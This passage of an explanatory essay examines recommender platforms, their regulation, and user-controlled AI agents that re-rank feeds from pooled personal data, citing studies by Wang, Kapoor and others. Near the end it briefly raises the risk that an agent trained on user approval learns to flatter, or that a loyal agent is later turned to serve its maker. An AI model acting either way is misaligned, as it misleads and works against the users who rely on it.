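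In the United States, people who say platforms harmed them have sued under ordinary liability law. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The verdict doesn't bind juries in the many similar cases. Each plaintiff has to show that a service's design caused their harm, and even in large experiments, researchers have trouble separating the effect of a feed from everything else in a person's life.

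New legislation could make the standards clearer. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and its 2025 consultation covered addictive design, unfair personalisation and "dark patterns", interfaces that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In the United States, according to Ji and colleagues, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. That ban would still allow the sponsored loan in most cases, since most people who are short on rent are adults.

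Serwin and colleagues think that a national US privacy law is unlikely in the near term and that state laws have become more important as a result.

### Software on the user's side

A user-side agent could keep the profile but let the user set the objective, an option Article 38 doesn't provide. Article 20 of the GDPR already gives people in the EU the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a service, and Google, Amazon and Meta offer tools for downloading it. The downloads are huge and hard to read, but language models can interpret them.

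The user could then add facts that no platform records, such as that a laptop search was for a gift. When the user opened a video site, the agent would fetch a list of candidate videos and reorder it. If it had a record that the user had ordered a tap washer the day before, it could drop the reviews of taps.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, expect platforms to keep supplying and matching content while the agent makes the final selection. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent could also negotiate with the platform, passing on requests such as dropping a topic for a while or showing more variety without sensational posts. The experiments on polarisation used browser extensions to reorder people's feeds, which shows that re-ranking can work without the platform's help, at least on a computer.

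Wang and colleagues tested the value of pooled data with 15 people, who downloaded their own records and processed them with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code. In the first task, the agent was given a year of a participant's history and had to pick out the products that person bought on Amazon over the next three months, which were mixed into a list with 40 others. In the second, it suggested 20 YouTube videos, half of them close to the person's known interests and half meant to explore new ones. Participants didn't know which data the agent had used when they judged whether they wanted to watch each video.

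| Result | Data from one platform | Data from several platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: at least one real purchase in the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Amazon: share of real purchases in the top five | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| YouTube: wanted videos among those close to known interests | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| YouTube: wanted videos among those exploring new interests | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The largest gain was in finding new interests, where a single platform's records help least. If this result holds with more people, it would help counter limited exposure, since someone's purchases or searches might reveal a taste for jazz even if their feed has never shown them any.

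The experiment doesn't show that a user's own agent beats a platform. The same agent made the choices in both columns, and the researchers didn't compare it with the recommenders that Amazon and YouTube use. Those recommenders also learn from millions of other customers. A personal agent lacks this information, although a language model's general knowledge may partly make up for it. The test also measured accuracy rather than loyalty, and an agent that predicts purchases better would be just as useful to a shop.

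### Advocates or platform agents?

Whether such an agent helps the user depends on who controls it. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish "platform agents", which act for the company that runs them, from "agent advocates", which act only for the user. They expect platform agents to dominate by default, because platforms already have the users, the data and the money, and can buy or obstruct smaller rivals.

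Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents would increase the platforms' power over people. A recommender uses statistical patterns to influence large populations slightly, but an agent that handles someone's shopping, email and news would know them as a close friend would. People would also do less of their own research, so they would have fewer chances to notice a bad deal.

An advocate could reverse some of this. It could read a platform on the user's behalf and bring back what is useful, without exposing the user to tracking or adverts. It could combine several feeds into one and make it easier to try a new service. It could decide whether an article is worth a few cents, a decision that takes most people more effort than the article is worth.

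To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for capable AI models that platforms don't own, public access to computing power, common technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms shutting agents out. They say advocates would be better for everyone than the default. That seems too strong, because they also accept that platform agents may be more convenient and that advocates could help people with bad intentions.

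### Would people use it?

Existing controls give reason for caution, because few people use them and they may do little for those who do. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla studied more than 20,000 volunteers who used YouTube. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, but "not interested" prevented only 11% and a dislike 12%.

Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are content, because many may have concluded that the controls do little. Controls can work if the software responds to them, as when Facebook's feed learned from clicks on the small X on posts, or when travellers asked an assistant for a neutral table of flights.

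An agent could spare people most of the effort by applying a wish everywhere after they state it once. But most people would probably use whichever agent came with their phone or browser. Kapoor and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use platform-run chatbots even though alternatives exist.

### Blocked access, divided loyalty and one large profile

Platforms can refuse to give agents access. Wang and colleagues point to Facebook, which gradually restricted outside access to its data as the data became more valuable. Even where the law requires access, platforms have reason to comply as little as possible. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents that use their ordinary interfaces, and perhaps to make platforms provide a direct connection for authorised agents.

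An agent's maker has to earn money, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a company may begin with a loyal product and later turn it into a platform agent. Openly available models offer some protection because users could move to another provider or run the model themselves, but these models don't guarantee loyalty. An agent trained on its user's approval might learn to flatter the user, and researchers haven't solved the general problem of making an agent reliably do what its user wants.

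Privacy is the most serious objection to pooling data. Today each platform sees part of someone's life, but an agent's provider could see nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues concede that this could be worse than the present situation. Liu and colleagues add that a system may combine harmless records to infer an illness or a debt that the person never mentioned. In the experiment, participants kept their raw exports on their own computers and removed identifying details before a model processed the data. Wang and colleagues expect that models will increasingly run on people's own devices. Until then, they suggest using secure hardware that prevents the operator from reading or keeping the data.

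The law could also bind the agent's maker. Benthall and Shekman describe how the EU's Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022, treats companies that manage data on people's behalf as fiduciaries. These "data intermediaries" must act in those people's best interests and may use the data only to provide that service. They also can't base their prices on whether a customer uses their other products.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest a similar approach for agents, using a credential to certify that an agent has a fiduciary duty to its user. Khan and Pozen's objection about advertisers would be weaker here, at least for a company whose only customers are the people its agent represents.
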